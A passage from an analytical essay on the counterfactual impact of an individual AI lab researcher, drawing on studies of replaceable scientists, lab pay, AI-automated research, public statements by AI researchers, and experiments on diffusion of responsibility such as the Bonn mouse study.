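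A lasting fall suggests that the collaborators never found an equally good substitute. The formula 1 − r·s omits this loss because it counts only a person's own output. If a star had forty collaborators (an invented number), a loss of 5 to 8 per cent each would add up to the work of two or three people.

Whole subfields coped better with the loss of a leading researcher. Economists compared the subfields of 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died early with similar subfields that had lost nobody. Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators dropped steeply, but papers by outsiders rose by about 8 per cent, and an unusual number of those went on to attract many citations. The outsiders did different work from the scientists they replaced. It seems the eminent scientists had been keeping them out, perhaps without meaning to.

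The economist Fabian Waldinger studied German universities after the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists in 1933. Some departments lost many people and others lost none. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed were no less productive after losing eminent colleagues from their own departments. But in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), he estimated that losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's total output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the damage lasted for decades. The most eminent scientists were the hardest to replace. Losing a tenth of its buildings to wartime bombing lowered a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments soon recovered.

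Germany's loss was larger than the world's, because many of the expelled scientists kept working in Britain or the United States. Similarly, when a star researcher leaves for a rival, the lab may suffer badly while the field hardly slows.

These studies are more informative about the most famous researcher at an AI lab than about Hanna, because their subjects were chosen for their eminence. A professor's research programme ends when the professor dies, whereas AI lab staff share a codebase, so a colleague can often take over the work quickly. The mass expulsions also removed people whom German departments would have hired as replacements. I expect the results to overstate how much a lab loses when one ordinary engineer leaves.

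### What labs will pay

AI companies behave as though some people are hard to replace. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, after he turned down roughly half as much. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of that year that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Deitke's offer comes to about $62.5 million a year, around forty times that average.

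A sensible employer pays a premium only for what somebody adds beyond the next candidate. But when a lot of money is at stake, a small advantage can justify a large premium. Suppose a researcher decides how to use $10 billion of computing power and wastes 1 per cent less of it than the next candidate would, saving $100 million. That researcher could be worth a nine-figure offer while being 99 per cent replaceable (s = 0.99).

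Some of the money also buys things that don't speed up the field. A company that hires from a rival learns what the rival has tried, and the rival loses a good researcher. Both are worth money to the company, but the total amount of AI research may stay the same.

The average stock award is a bigger problem for Hanna's argument than the record offer. A company with many equally good applicants would have little reason to pay its ordinary staff an average of $1.5 million each in stock. Part of that figure reflects a rising share price, and part of it discourages people from taking their knowledge to a competitor, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone could do the job.

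### Ideas and computing power

Hanna's work matters less if AI improves mainly because companies buy more chips. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who has seen the internal figures, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. Hanna's job is to make training cheaper, so her kind of work appears to be driving much of the progress.

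Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. This makes each researcher more replaceable. If Hanna leaves, her share of the chips goes to a colleague with another promising experiment, and the lab loses only the difference in value between the two experiments.

An idea's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help more in larger training runs. In his made-up example, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. Its inventor might take credit for the whole fourfold gain, although most of it appeared only because somebody else paid for a bigger run.

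### When AI does the research

AI systems now do much of the work at these labs. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

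METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

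Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The public numbers also depend on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much more each researcher was getting done, given that Anthropic was producing eight times as much code. Coding is only part of the job, so eight times the code means less than eight times the research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, in a standard economic model. Every model Kwa tried gave a factor above 2, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before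 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree, and a team can easily write more code without having more good ideas.

Kwa also guesses that multiplying researchers' output by 3.5 would only double the speed of progress, because progress needs computing power too. If the same relationship holds for small changes, losing 1 per cent of the research output slows progress by about 0.55 per cent. That would cut Hanna's 38 minutes to 21. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly stress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that making progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

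Doubling the lab's pace doesn't by itself change the 38-minute delay. The lab loses twice as much progress to Hanna's absence, but it also makes up the loss twice as fast. How the delay changes after that depends on the source of the next acceleration. If better AI speeds up AI research, the lab will get each later speed-up 38 minutes late and will still be 38 minutes behind at the end. If the acceleration comes from chips that arrive on a fixed date, the lab will recover some of the time.

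Automation does change r and s. With Claude's help, a newcomer can learn an unfamiliar codebase sooner, and colleagues can set their own AI agents to work on whatever Hanna left unfinished. Part of Hanna's job is turning clear specifications into working code, and part is deciding what hundreds of agents should work on. Engineers who mostly write code to specification have become much easier to replace, but people who direct the agents may have become harder to replace, because a slightly better choice now affects far more work.

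Lifland and colleagues expect humans to lose even the second role soon. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the best humans in the world and no AI. If that happens, the replacement excuse will become true of nearly every human researcher, but it would not apply retrospectively to those whose work made it happen sooner.

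### A range for r·s

For a typical engineer, r·s is probably between 0.8 and 0.97 over a stay of several years. The low end applies if the vacancy and slow start are the same as in the earlier example and the newcomer is also 10 per cent less productive. Over four years, the lab loses 4.5 months out of 48, or about 9 per cent, to the vacancy and slow start, and the lower productivity brings r·s down to about 0.8. The high end applies if the lab has a good queue of applicants and colleagues whose AI agents cover most of the gap.

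For a leading researcher, someone who sets the direction of a major project, a reasonable range is 0.5 to 0.9. Multiple discovery, the short lags between developers, and the competition for computing power support the high end. The low end rests on studies that found lasting damage after eminent scientists died or were expelled. None of those scientists worked at an AI company, and the studies did not measure r or s, so 0.5 is a judgement.

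The table converts these ranges into time, using the 263 minutes a year that the 2,000 people at Hanna's lab each contribute on average. It assumes a leading researcher contributes forty times as much, a multiple loosely based on the pay figures.

| | Typical engineer | Leading researcher |
|---|---|---|
| r·s | 0.8 to 0.97 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Fraction of the work that depends on the person | 3 to 20 per cent | 10 to 50 per cent |
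| Effect on the lab's progress, per year of work | 8 to 53 minutes | 18 hours to 3.7 days |

These figures are for effects on one lab. For the whole field, Kwa's guess about computing power would cut them by almost half, while counting the job that the replacement left behind would raise them. In Hanna's case the two corrections almost cancel, because including Ivo's old job raised her 38 minutes to 71, and 55 per cent of 71 is 39. The largest remaining uncertainty is how soon rival labs would have found the same savings and what their researchers would have done with the time instead. This can't be determined from the lags between models, and it could shrink all of these figures considerably.

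## What do people at AI labs say about their own impact?

Hanna says her work changes very little. Some real people who build AI while fearing it say the same. But more of those who have explained themselves in public say their work does good, or that it does some harm but more good. Most who have spoken publicly are famous, senior or leaving their jobs. An engineer who finds the question uncomfortable probably doesn't publish an essay about it, so Hanna's answer may be more common inside the labs than in print.

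### "The normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had just left Google when he told The New York Times (1 May 2023) that part of him now regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Hinton himself called the thought that somebody else would have made his discoveries an excuse and a consolation, and it evidently hadn't consoled him completely, though people often quote the remark as a confession of bad reasoning. He was looking back on his career and had no job left to defend, so a wish to keep his salary can't explain the remark, but a wish to feel better about the past might. We can be more confident that somebody else would have made the discoveries than about when they would have made them.

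Elon Musk gave a similar reason for working on AI, which he once called "far more dangerous than nukes". In June 2025 he said that he had been dragging his feet for fear of making *Terminator* real, but then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and decided that he would rather take part than watch. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, quotes him as an example of this attitude. Musk is much harder to replace than Hanna, because very few people can raise the money for a frontier lab. The replacement excuse is also only half of his reasoning, because he wants to take part.

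Ordinary believers in the argument are easier to find in online discussions. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that safety researchers do harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because their findings help make products and their presence makes the company look responsible. One reader replied that if you turn down such a job, someone less skilled and less motivated towards safety will take it. The reader also defended capabilities jobs, arguing that you do work that "someone else would do just about as well" but bring a concern for safety that the other person would lack.

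On this view, another hire could replace a researcher's coding but not their willingness to raise concerns. That could be true, because the next candidate for a capabilities job may be just as good an engineer and care less about safety. But the view is convenient, because it lets researchers discount the harm from their work and still count the benefit, and the reader offered no evidence for either claim.

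### A slight slowing down

Holden Karnofsky has made a more careful version of the claim. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, and joined Anthropic in 2025. That July, Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast and asked whether other companies would slow down if Anthropic dropped out of the race. Karnofsky also considered what would happen if everyone in the world who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because plenty of other people want to win and would take over the investment and much of the talent.

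Karnofsky imagines everyone leaving at once, so he doesn't make the mistake of assuming that a whole workforce is as replaceable as one person. He concedes that people who share his fears are currently speeding AI up, and says he would like it to go more slowly, other things being equal. But he thinks this harm is small, and that their leaving would be bad on balance, because he believes a competitive company that cares about safety can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't.

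Even a "slight" slowdown can matter enormously, as an example with mostly invented inputs shows. Suppose that a fifth of capabilities researchers share Karnofsky's fears, that all of them leave, and that the labs replace half of them. The field then loses a tenth of its research output. Thomas Kwa's guess about computing power, which cut Hanna's 38 minutes to 21, implies that AI progress would slow by nearly 6 per cent, so two years of progress would take about six weeks longer. If each month's delay lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, as in Hanna's example, those six weeks would save about 11 million lives in expectation. Karnofsky's case therefore has to rest on the benefits of staying.

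Part of his case is ethical. He agrees that if everybody in AI wanted to slow down and raced only because the others did, racing would be wrong in the way that littering is wrong. But he thinks too many of the other players don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the danger, and some may not care about it. He says they would celebrate if Anthropic withdrew.

He also told Wiblin that he is not neutral, because his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder. He said this would be true wherever he worked, and that it was one reason he joined Anthropic, since a non-profit's main asset is its neutrality and he couldn't offer that.

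A year later, some of the other players said publicly that they wanted a way to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A GitHub user called akrolsmir copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when there were 1,134. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 583 at OpenAI, Google or Meta, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

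This is some evidence against Karnofsky's picture of rivals who would simply be delighted to see Anthropic go, but it doesn't refute him. Signing was easy, most of the signatories don't set company policy, and they asked for the ability to slow down, which some of them hoped never to use. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, signed while warning that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good.

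According to the statement, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic commented, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Like the replacement excuse, this argument is based on the small effect of one party stopping. But someone who thinks that stopping alone is useless and stopping together would work has a reason to organise, while Hanna's version of the excuse gives her a reason to carry on as before.

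Seventy of the petition's signatories left comments, but hardly any discussed what their own work adds. They wrote about companies, governments and the AI race. Swante Scholz of Google came closest, worrying that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, wrote that every individual has an impact and a responsibility, but didn't describe his own. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team at Anthropic that trains the base models behind Claude, wrote that AI had greatly increased the company's rate of progress and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. He didn't say how much of the increase was due to him, though one wouldn't really expect that in a petition comment.

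### The careful developer

Anthropic's official argument is that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, so it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. The company calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted with scorn. Anthropic used similar reasoning in February 2026, when it gave up its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that pausing while "less careful actors" carried on could make the world less safe, according to Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*.

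For Anthropic to have done little harm and much good, it must have had little effect on how fast AI develops but a large effect on how safely it develops. Both can be true if safety spreads between companies more easily than speed does. Karnofsky described three ways safety might spread. Anthropic can devise safety measures so cheap that competitors adopt them. It can attract recruits by being responsible, which puts pressure on competitors to be responsible too. And it can tell the world what powerful models are doing.

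But competitors can also adopt cheaper training methods. Anthropic evidently took that possibility seriously when it redacted METR's evidence for fear of speeding up other developers. If the company counts the safety ideas its competitors pick up, it should also count the capabilities they pick up and the pressure they feel when it releases a better model.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 and weighed both sides of the decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building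 it. He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway.

Carlsmith accepts a form of the replacement excuse for companies, but not every form. His example of a bad one is someone who says that others will build it regardless and "I want to be part of the action", which is very nearly what Musk had said five months earlier. He also says that the clear solution in principle is to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand it far better.

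Carlsmith then asks whether Anthropic does more good than harm. He weighs the good that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do against Anthropic's "marginal role" in intensifying the race and bringing dangerous AI closer. He tentatively concludes that Anthropic is net positive, partly because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without the company. In a footnote, he warns that anyone imagining this must also consider what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. That is the right comparison, but it is very hard to make, for the same reason it was hard to trace where Ivo came from and who replaced him.

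Carlsmith treats his own effect as a separate question. He thinks that somebody who joins a harmful organisation should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does. But a particular person's work may have the opposite effect, and he believes some of his friends do good at companies that he thinks are more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. His own job would be to help design Claude's character, and he considers himself especially well suited to it. He justifies himself by saying that few people could do this job, which in the earlier arithmetic amounts to claiming a low *s*, whereas Hanna excuses herself by saying that anybody could do hers.

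The post also discusses the influence of a high salary and company shares. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. One reader was not persuaded, commenting that he had written "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and then concluded the opposite. Another replied that Carlsmith gave the arguments different weights. Both readings fit what he wrote, so a published argument is not enough to establish whether someone is biased.

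In a reply to Ellen, 80,000 Hours similarly said that a job at an AI lab can be the best career step for some of its readers, even if the job isn't in safety.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a public statement organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety attacked the company's case. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, warned about companies that persuade themselves that the world is better off if they dominate it. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic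 Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

Hendrycks thinks Anthropic exaggerates how much good it does, whereas Hanna may underestimate how much harm she does. Both errors can make it easier to go to work. Anthropic's employees also had more at stake than ever that week, because the share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. But the statement is about the company's conduct and isn't evidence of what its employees believe. Some of the signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

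### Small changes to big things

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in online comments in 2026 that the thinking of safety researchers at the labs is "extremely distorted". He said they have incentives to do work that also improves capabilities or goes into the product, and to avoid looking too hard for ways a method that works now might fail later. He also said they come to believe that it is good for their company to go faster and win. He thought this was especially bad at Anthropic, whose main competitor is his employer. He added that lab researchers overrate what insiders know and underrate work done elsewhere.

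He described one of the distortions as subtle. People at a lab can easily come to explain all of their impact as tiny changes to something big, at the expense of more ambitious work.

Gao's complaint is about how researchers account for the good they do, but it also creates a problem for Hanna's account of the harm. Suppose a safety researcher makes Claude or ChatGPT very slightly more honest. Because a vast number of people use these systems, the researcher can reasonably call this a large benefit. The same reasoning turned Hanna's 38 minutes into 7,000 expected deaths. A researcher who multiplies a tiny improvement by a billion users has no good reason to call a tiny acceleration negligible when it affects eight billion people. Gao didn't say that his colleagues do both, but it would be worth finding out whether they do.

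Gao said that typical lab employees underpredict both capabilities progress and alarming alignment failures, which he took as evidence of distortion. Someone replying to him pointed out that many outsiders have also underpredicted capabilities, so working at a lab may not be the cause. Gao thought the online community where he was writing was distorted in roughly the opposite direction, though much closer to sane. His testimony is valuable because he works among the people he describes and was criticising his own side, but it is one man's impression of his colleagues.

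### Looking the other way

A researcher can also feel blameless without claiming to be replaceable. The harm a person expects to cause is roughly the size of the danger multiplied by their share of it, so someone who thinks the danger is small or remote doesn't need to believe their share is small.

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on how people might lose control of AI. He understood the argument, but it didn't change his belief that AI research was on a good path. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". At the time he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries off. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind, and when he wrote the essay he was 90 per cent confident that it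 would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Bengio says that people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that it hurts to think they may have contributed to something terribly destructive. He says human nature leads them to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He includes himself in this, and warns people on both sides of the debate to watch for self-serving bias, especially when they feel certain.

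Bengio's essay is about as close as a leading researcher has come to describing motivated reasoning from within. But it is a recollection, and people usually don't notice motivated reasoning at the time. Bengio had reasonable grounds for his earlier opinion, because the AI systems of 2019 were weak, and he changed it within months of seeing much stronger ones. Either motivated reasoning or an ordinary response to the evidence he had could explain what the essay describes.

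Yudkowsky and Soares give several explanations for why engineers keep working on AI. The first, a cynical one, is that engineers believe AI will probably kill everyone and that their own choices hardly affect the probability, and in the meantime the job brings them money, respect and interesting toys. They think this is part of the explanation, since some people at the labs say it outright, but not the main part.

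They give more weight to a culture that has got used to extreme risk. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, which is at least ten thousand times higher. Another explanation they give is the ordinary optimism of people attached to a favourite solution. They also suspect that many who talk about extinction don't really believe in it, at least not as people believe in traffic when they cross a road. Finally, they point to selection, since none of the people who thought in 2015 that controlling superintelligence might be very hard founded OpenAI.

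Yudkowsky and Soares observe that engineers now say China will build superintelligence if they don't, but that nobody said this when OpenAI began. They guess that the argument sounds like a justification but was not the original motive. This inference is weaker than it looks, because Chinese developers were not within three months of the leaders in 2015. The argument is better now than it would have been then, and a person can acquire a good reason for something they already do. Yudkowsky and Soares present much of their account as guesswork, based on history and on talking to people in the field. They have also spent years warning that this technology will kill everyone, so they are not disinterested observers of the people who ignored them.

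Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the stakes well but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", as CTech quoted him. If he is right, many people at OpenAI underestimate the danger, while people at Anthropic think their own contribution is important and good, so neither group is making Hanna's claim.

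Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that many of his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company.

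Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he was accusing his former colleagues at some cost to himself. His departure also drew publicity, which the formula 1 − r·s omits. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Anthropic could hire another researcher to do his work, but that wouldn't undo the publicity. Views don't measure whether anybody slowed down, though, and most researchers who resign don't get an audience that large.

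### Interviews with practitioners

Public statements can't show how common each argument is. Social scientists have interviewed AI practitioners about responsibility, but mostly outside the frontier labs. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia. The practitioners assigned some responsibility to the powerful organisations that set the terms of the work, some to the users of the finished product, and some to the AI systems themselves, which can develop in ways their makers don't control. They also accepted some responsibility themselves, but saw it as limited by how little they could decide.

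Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. Responsible AI guidelines ask engineers to think about how their systems might cause harm, but many of the 27 didn't think such questions were theirs to answer, or that they had the power to act on them. AI products combine modules from many makers, and the engineers often thought the ethical work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

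These engineers were making a claim about responsibility ("that's someone else's job"), whereas Hanna is making one about cause (someone else would do her job if she didn't). An engineer could know that a product would fail without their module and still think that its misuse is the customer's problem. People at a lab where thousands each handle a small part of a model could plausibly take the same attitude. But the samples were small, and interviews of this kind are better at showing which arguments people use than how many people use them. Neither study was about people who think their work might kill everyone, and such people may reason differently.

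Nobody seems to have published a study that asked employees of frontier labs to estimate their own counterfactual impact, such as how many days AI would be delayed if they resigned. METR's staff could have asked this when they interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic in 2026, but they were studying how fast the company was moving.

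## Do people behave worse when responsibility is shared?

The experiments on shared responsibility also come from outside the frontier labs, and most participants were students. The oldest work concerns strangers who need help.

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané invited students at New York University to discuss the problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a student said he was prone to seizures, and a few minutes later he began to choke and ask for help. Among students who believed that nobody else could hear him, 85 per cent went for help before the fit ended. The figure was 62 per cent among those who believed that one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among those who believed that four others were. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands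 when the experimenter came in, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide whether to help.

But the victim needs only one helper. Suppose all five listeners had been real people, each with an independent 31 per cent chance of going for help. The chance of at least one going would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. With two listeners at 62 per cent each, it would be 86 per cent. So although each person was much less likely to help in a larger group, the victim would have been about as likely to get help at all three group sizes.

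*When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) uses a laboratory experiment and data from earlier field experiments on bystanders to study situations in which a sacrifice by one person is enough. Whether a group does worse than one person alone depends on how common moral people are.

Later research also limits the classic claim. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined about a hundred comparisons, covering more than 7,700 people, and found that the presence of others made each person less likely to help, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. But the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because danger makes the need for help obvious and other bystanders can offer protection. In 2019 Richard Philpot and colleagues reported that at least one bystander stepped in during 91 per cent of 219 street conflicts caught on security cameras in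 Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, and that this was more likely when more people were there. That doesn't contradict the seizure experiment, because Philpot's team measured whether anyone helped rather than how likely each person was to help.

Bystanders are a poor model for Hanna in any case. A student who goes for help knows the victim will get it, but a researcher who refuses to do capabilities work may find that somebody else does it. Falk and colleagues point out this difference, and add that bystanders may hold back because they hope someone more able will step in, or because they see other people doing nothing and conclude nothing is wrong. Bystanders also only fail to prevent a harm, whereas Hanna, if her fears are right, helps cause one.

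### Eight people and eight mice

The mouse experiment that Falk and his colleagues ran in Bonn in 2012 comes closer. In one condition, 124 people, mostly students, each decided alone whether to take ten euros. If they did, a laboratory would gas a healthy young mouse that would otherwise live for about two more years. They had all watched a video of mice dying this way, and 46 per cent took the money.

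Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who took the ten euros kept them, whatever the others did, but if even one person took the money, all eight mice died. Group members chose at the same time and couldn't communicate. This time 58.6 per cent took the money. At least one person in each of the sixteen groups took it, so all 128 mice died.

(The mice were surplus laboratory animals, which laboratories routinely gas. The participants learned this only afterwards.)

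The rise of about 13 percentage points is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). If 46 per cent of the people in groups would have taken the money anyway, that accounts for about 59 of the 75 who did, and being in a group changed the decision of only about 16. But the comparison may understate the effect, because people in groups were risking eight mice instead of one. Nobody deciding alone was asked whether to kill eight mice for ten euros, but Falk's team estimated from a statistical model that only 9 per cent would have done so.

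The team then repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer in place of the mice. People could keep ten euros or have the experimenters donate fifteen. In groups of eight, a single person who kept the money cancelled the whole group's donation of 120 euros. A surprise second round followed. The table shows the percentage who kept the money.

| | Alone | In groups, all at once | In groups, one after another |
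|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46 | 59 | not tried |
| Charity, first round | 40 | 58 | 72 |
| Charity, second round | about 40 | 71 | 86 |

People who decided alone behaved much the same in both rounds. More of the people in groups took the money in the second round, after learning that somebody had destroyed the donation in the first.

### A convenient belief that was true

A person in a group could save the mice only if all seven others refused the money. Since 41.4 per cent of people refused, the chance of this was 0.414⁷, or about 0.2 per cent. A person deciding alone could save a mouse by giving up ten euros, but in a group the same ten euros saved, on average, about a sixtieth of a mouse, or one mouse per 600 euros or so.

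Participants who told themselves that the mice would die whatever they did were therefore almost certainly right, although the ten euros on offer gave them a reason to believe it. They would have been nearly as likely to be right if being in a group had not changed anyone's choice. If 54 per cent had refused, as people did when alone, the chance that all seven others refused would still have been only 1.3 per cent. For that chance to reach one half, 91 per cent would have had to refuse.

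On average, though, participants put their chance of being pivotal at 24 per cent, more than a hundred times too high. Part of the error seems to be arithmetic. In the charity version, people guessed fairly accurately how many others in their group would be selfish, but greatly overestimated the chance that none would be. People can make that mistake even when they have no stake in the answer. Falk's team also suggests that people may generally overestimate their own influence, perhaps because they want their actions to matter.

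People in groups behaved worse in the mouse experiment even though they overestimated their impact, and more accurate beliefs would probably have made them behave worse still. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that people in groups underestimate their impact.

Refusing the money had only a small chance of making a difference, but if it did, it would save eight mice instead of one. Someone who put that chance at 12.5 per cent should have expected a refusal to save one mouse on average, the same as when deciding alone. The median estimate was 10 per cent, which gives an average of 0.8 mice, so by their own estimate, a typical participant faced a choice only slightly worse than that of people deciding alone. Those who took the money because "it probably won't matter" may have considered the probability and forgotten the eight mice, which is the mistake Parfit warned about with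 small chances of large harms.

Hanna can't directly apply the 0.2 per cent to her own work, because it comes from a rule under which the second, third and eighth person to take the money did no harm by taking it. At a lab, the eighth researcher still adds something, and the earlier estimate of 38 minutes a year for Hanna already allows for her being replaced.

The belief that others will take the money can also be self-fulfilling. Some people will take it even when they are pivotal. This lowers everybody else's chance of being pivotal, so people with slightly stronger scruples take it too, which lowers the chance again. Falk's team estimated that with eight people this process would end with almost everyone taking the money except those who refuse on principle. With three people and the same eight mice, their model has three equilibria, at which 14, 66 or 86 per cent take it. The same people,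 caring just as much about mice, could end up at any of these, depending partly on what they expect of one another. If AI researchers are in a similar position, each may be carrying on because they correctly expect the others to.

### Cause or justification?

People who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal took the money much more often. Falk and Szech reported that 31 per cent of those who took it put their chance of being pivotal at zero, compared with 9 per cent of those who refused. At the other extreme, 17 people guessed that nobody else in their group would take the money, and only one of them took it.

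The experimenters asked about beliefs after the choice, so it's unclear whether people first judged that they wouldn't make a difference and then took the money. Someone who had just agreed to a mouse's death might have lowered their estimate of their own influence to feel better about it. Or they might have reasoned that if they took the money, other people probably did too. That inference is sensible, and it would produce the same pattern without any wish to feel innocent.

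To check for wishful estimates, Falk's team asked 87 people who took no part in the charity experiment to predict the chance of being pivotal, and paid them for accuracy. Their average was close to that of the participants, whose estimates were, if anything, slightly higher. This is decent evidence against a general bias towards the comfortable answer. But it compares only averages, and participants had opposite reasons to fool themselves. Those who kept the money would like to think their choice made no difference, while those who gave up ten euros would like to think it did. If both groups shaded their answers, the biases could have cancelled out in the average.

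A better test is to change what people believe before they choose. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman set up small markets of five buyers and five sellers, in which each completed trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. Before one unit came up for trade, they showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people were trying to trade at that point. Others saw figures from a session in which nobody was. The traders who had reason to expect more activity from others traded more themselves. So, at least in this market, believing that others will trade causes people to trade more. People may also adjust their beliefs after they choose.

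In the mouse experiment, five of the 28 people who were certain they couldn't change the outcome (18 per cent) refused the money anyway, as did three of 17 in the charity version. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules, but more likely they thought killing for money was wrong whether or not it changed anything. Some of Hanna's colleagues could reason this way too, and an argument about replaceability would not persuade them.

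### Going first and going second

In the sequential version of the charity experiment, people in groups of eight chose in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones had done. Once someone had destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 people who chose later took the money.

The people who went first behaved differently in the first round, when 43 per cent of them took the money, about the same as people deciding alone. They may have hoped to set an example, or not wanted to be the one who lost the donation. In that round, 13 of the 30 groups lost their donation at the first step, and only two of the other 17 kept it to the end. In the second round, 77 per cent of those who went first took the money.

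Whoever destroyed the donation almost always saw everyone after them take the money too. Those later people might have behaved differently if the donation had still been there, so their choices didn't prove that it would have been lost anyway, even though they seemed to. Similarly, a lab that starts a race and then sees its competitors speed up may conclude that they would have done so anyway. A researcher who joins today is more like someone near the end of the line, and can more plausibly claim to be changing little. The analogy is imperfect because the donation was already lost when those people chose, whereas the harm from AI isn't already complete.

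### Choosing the odds

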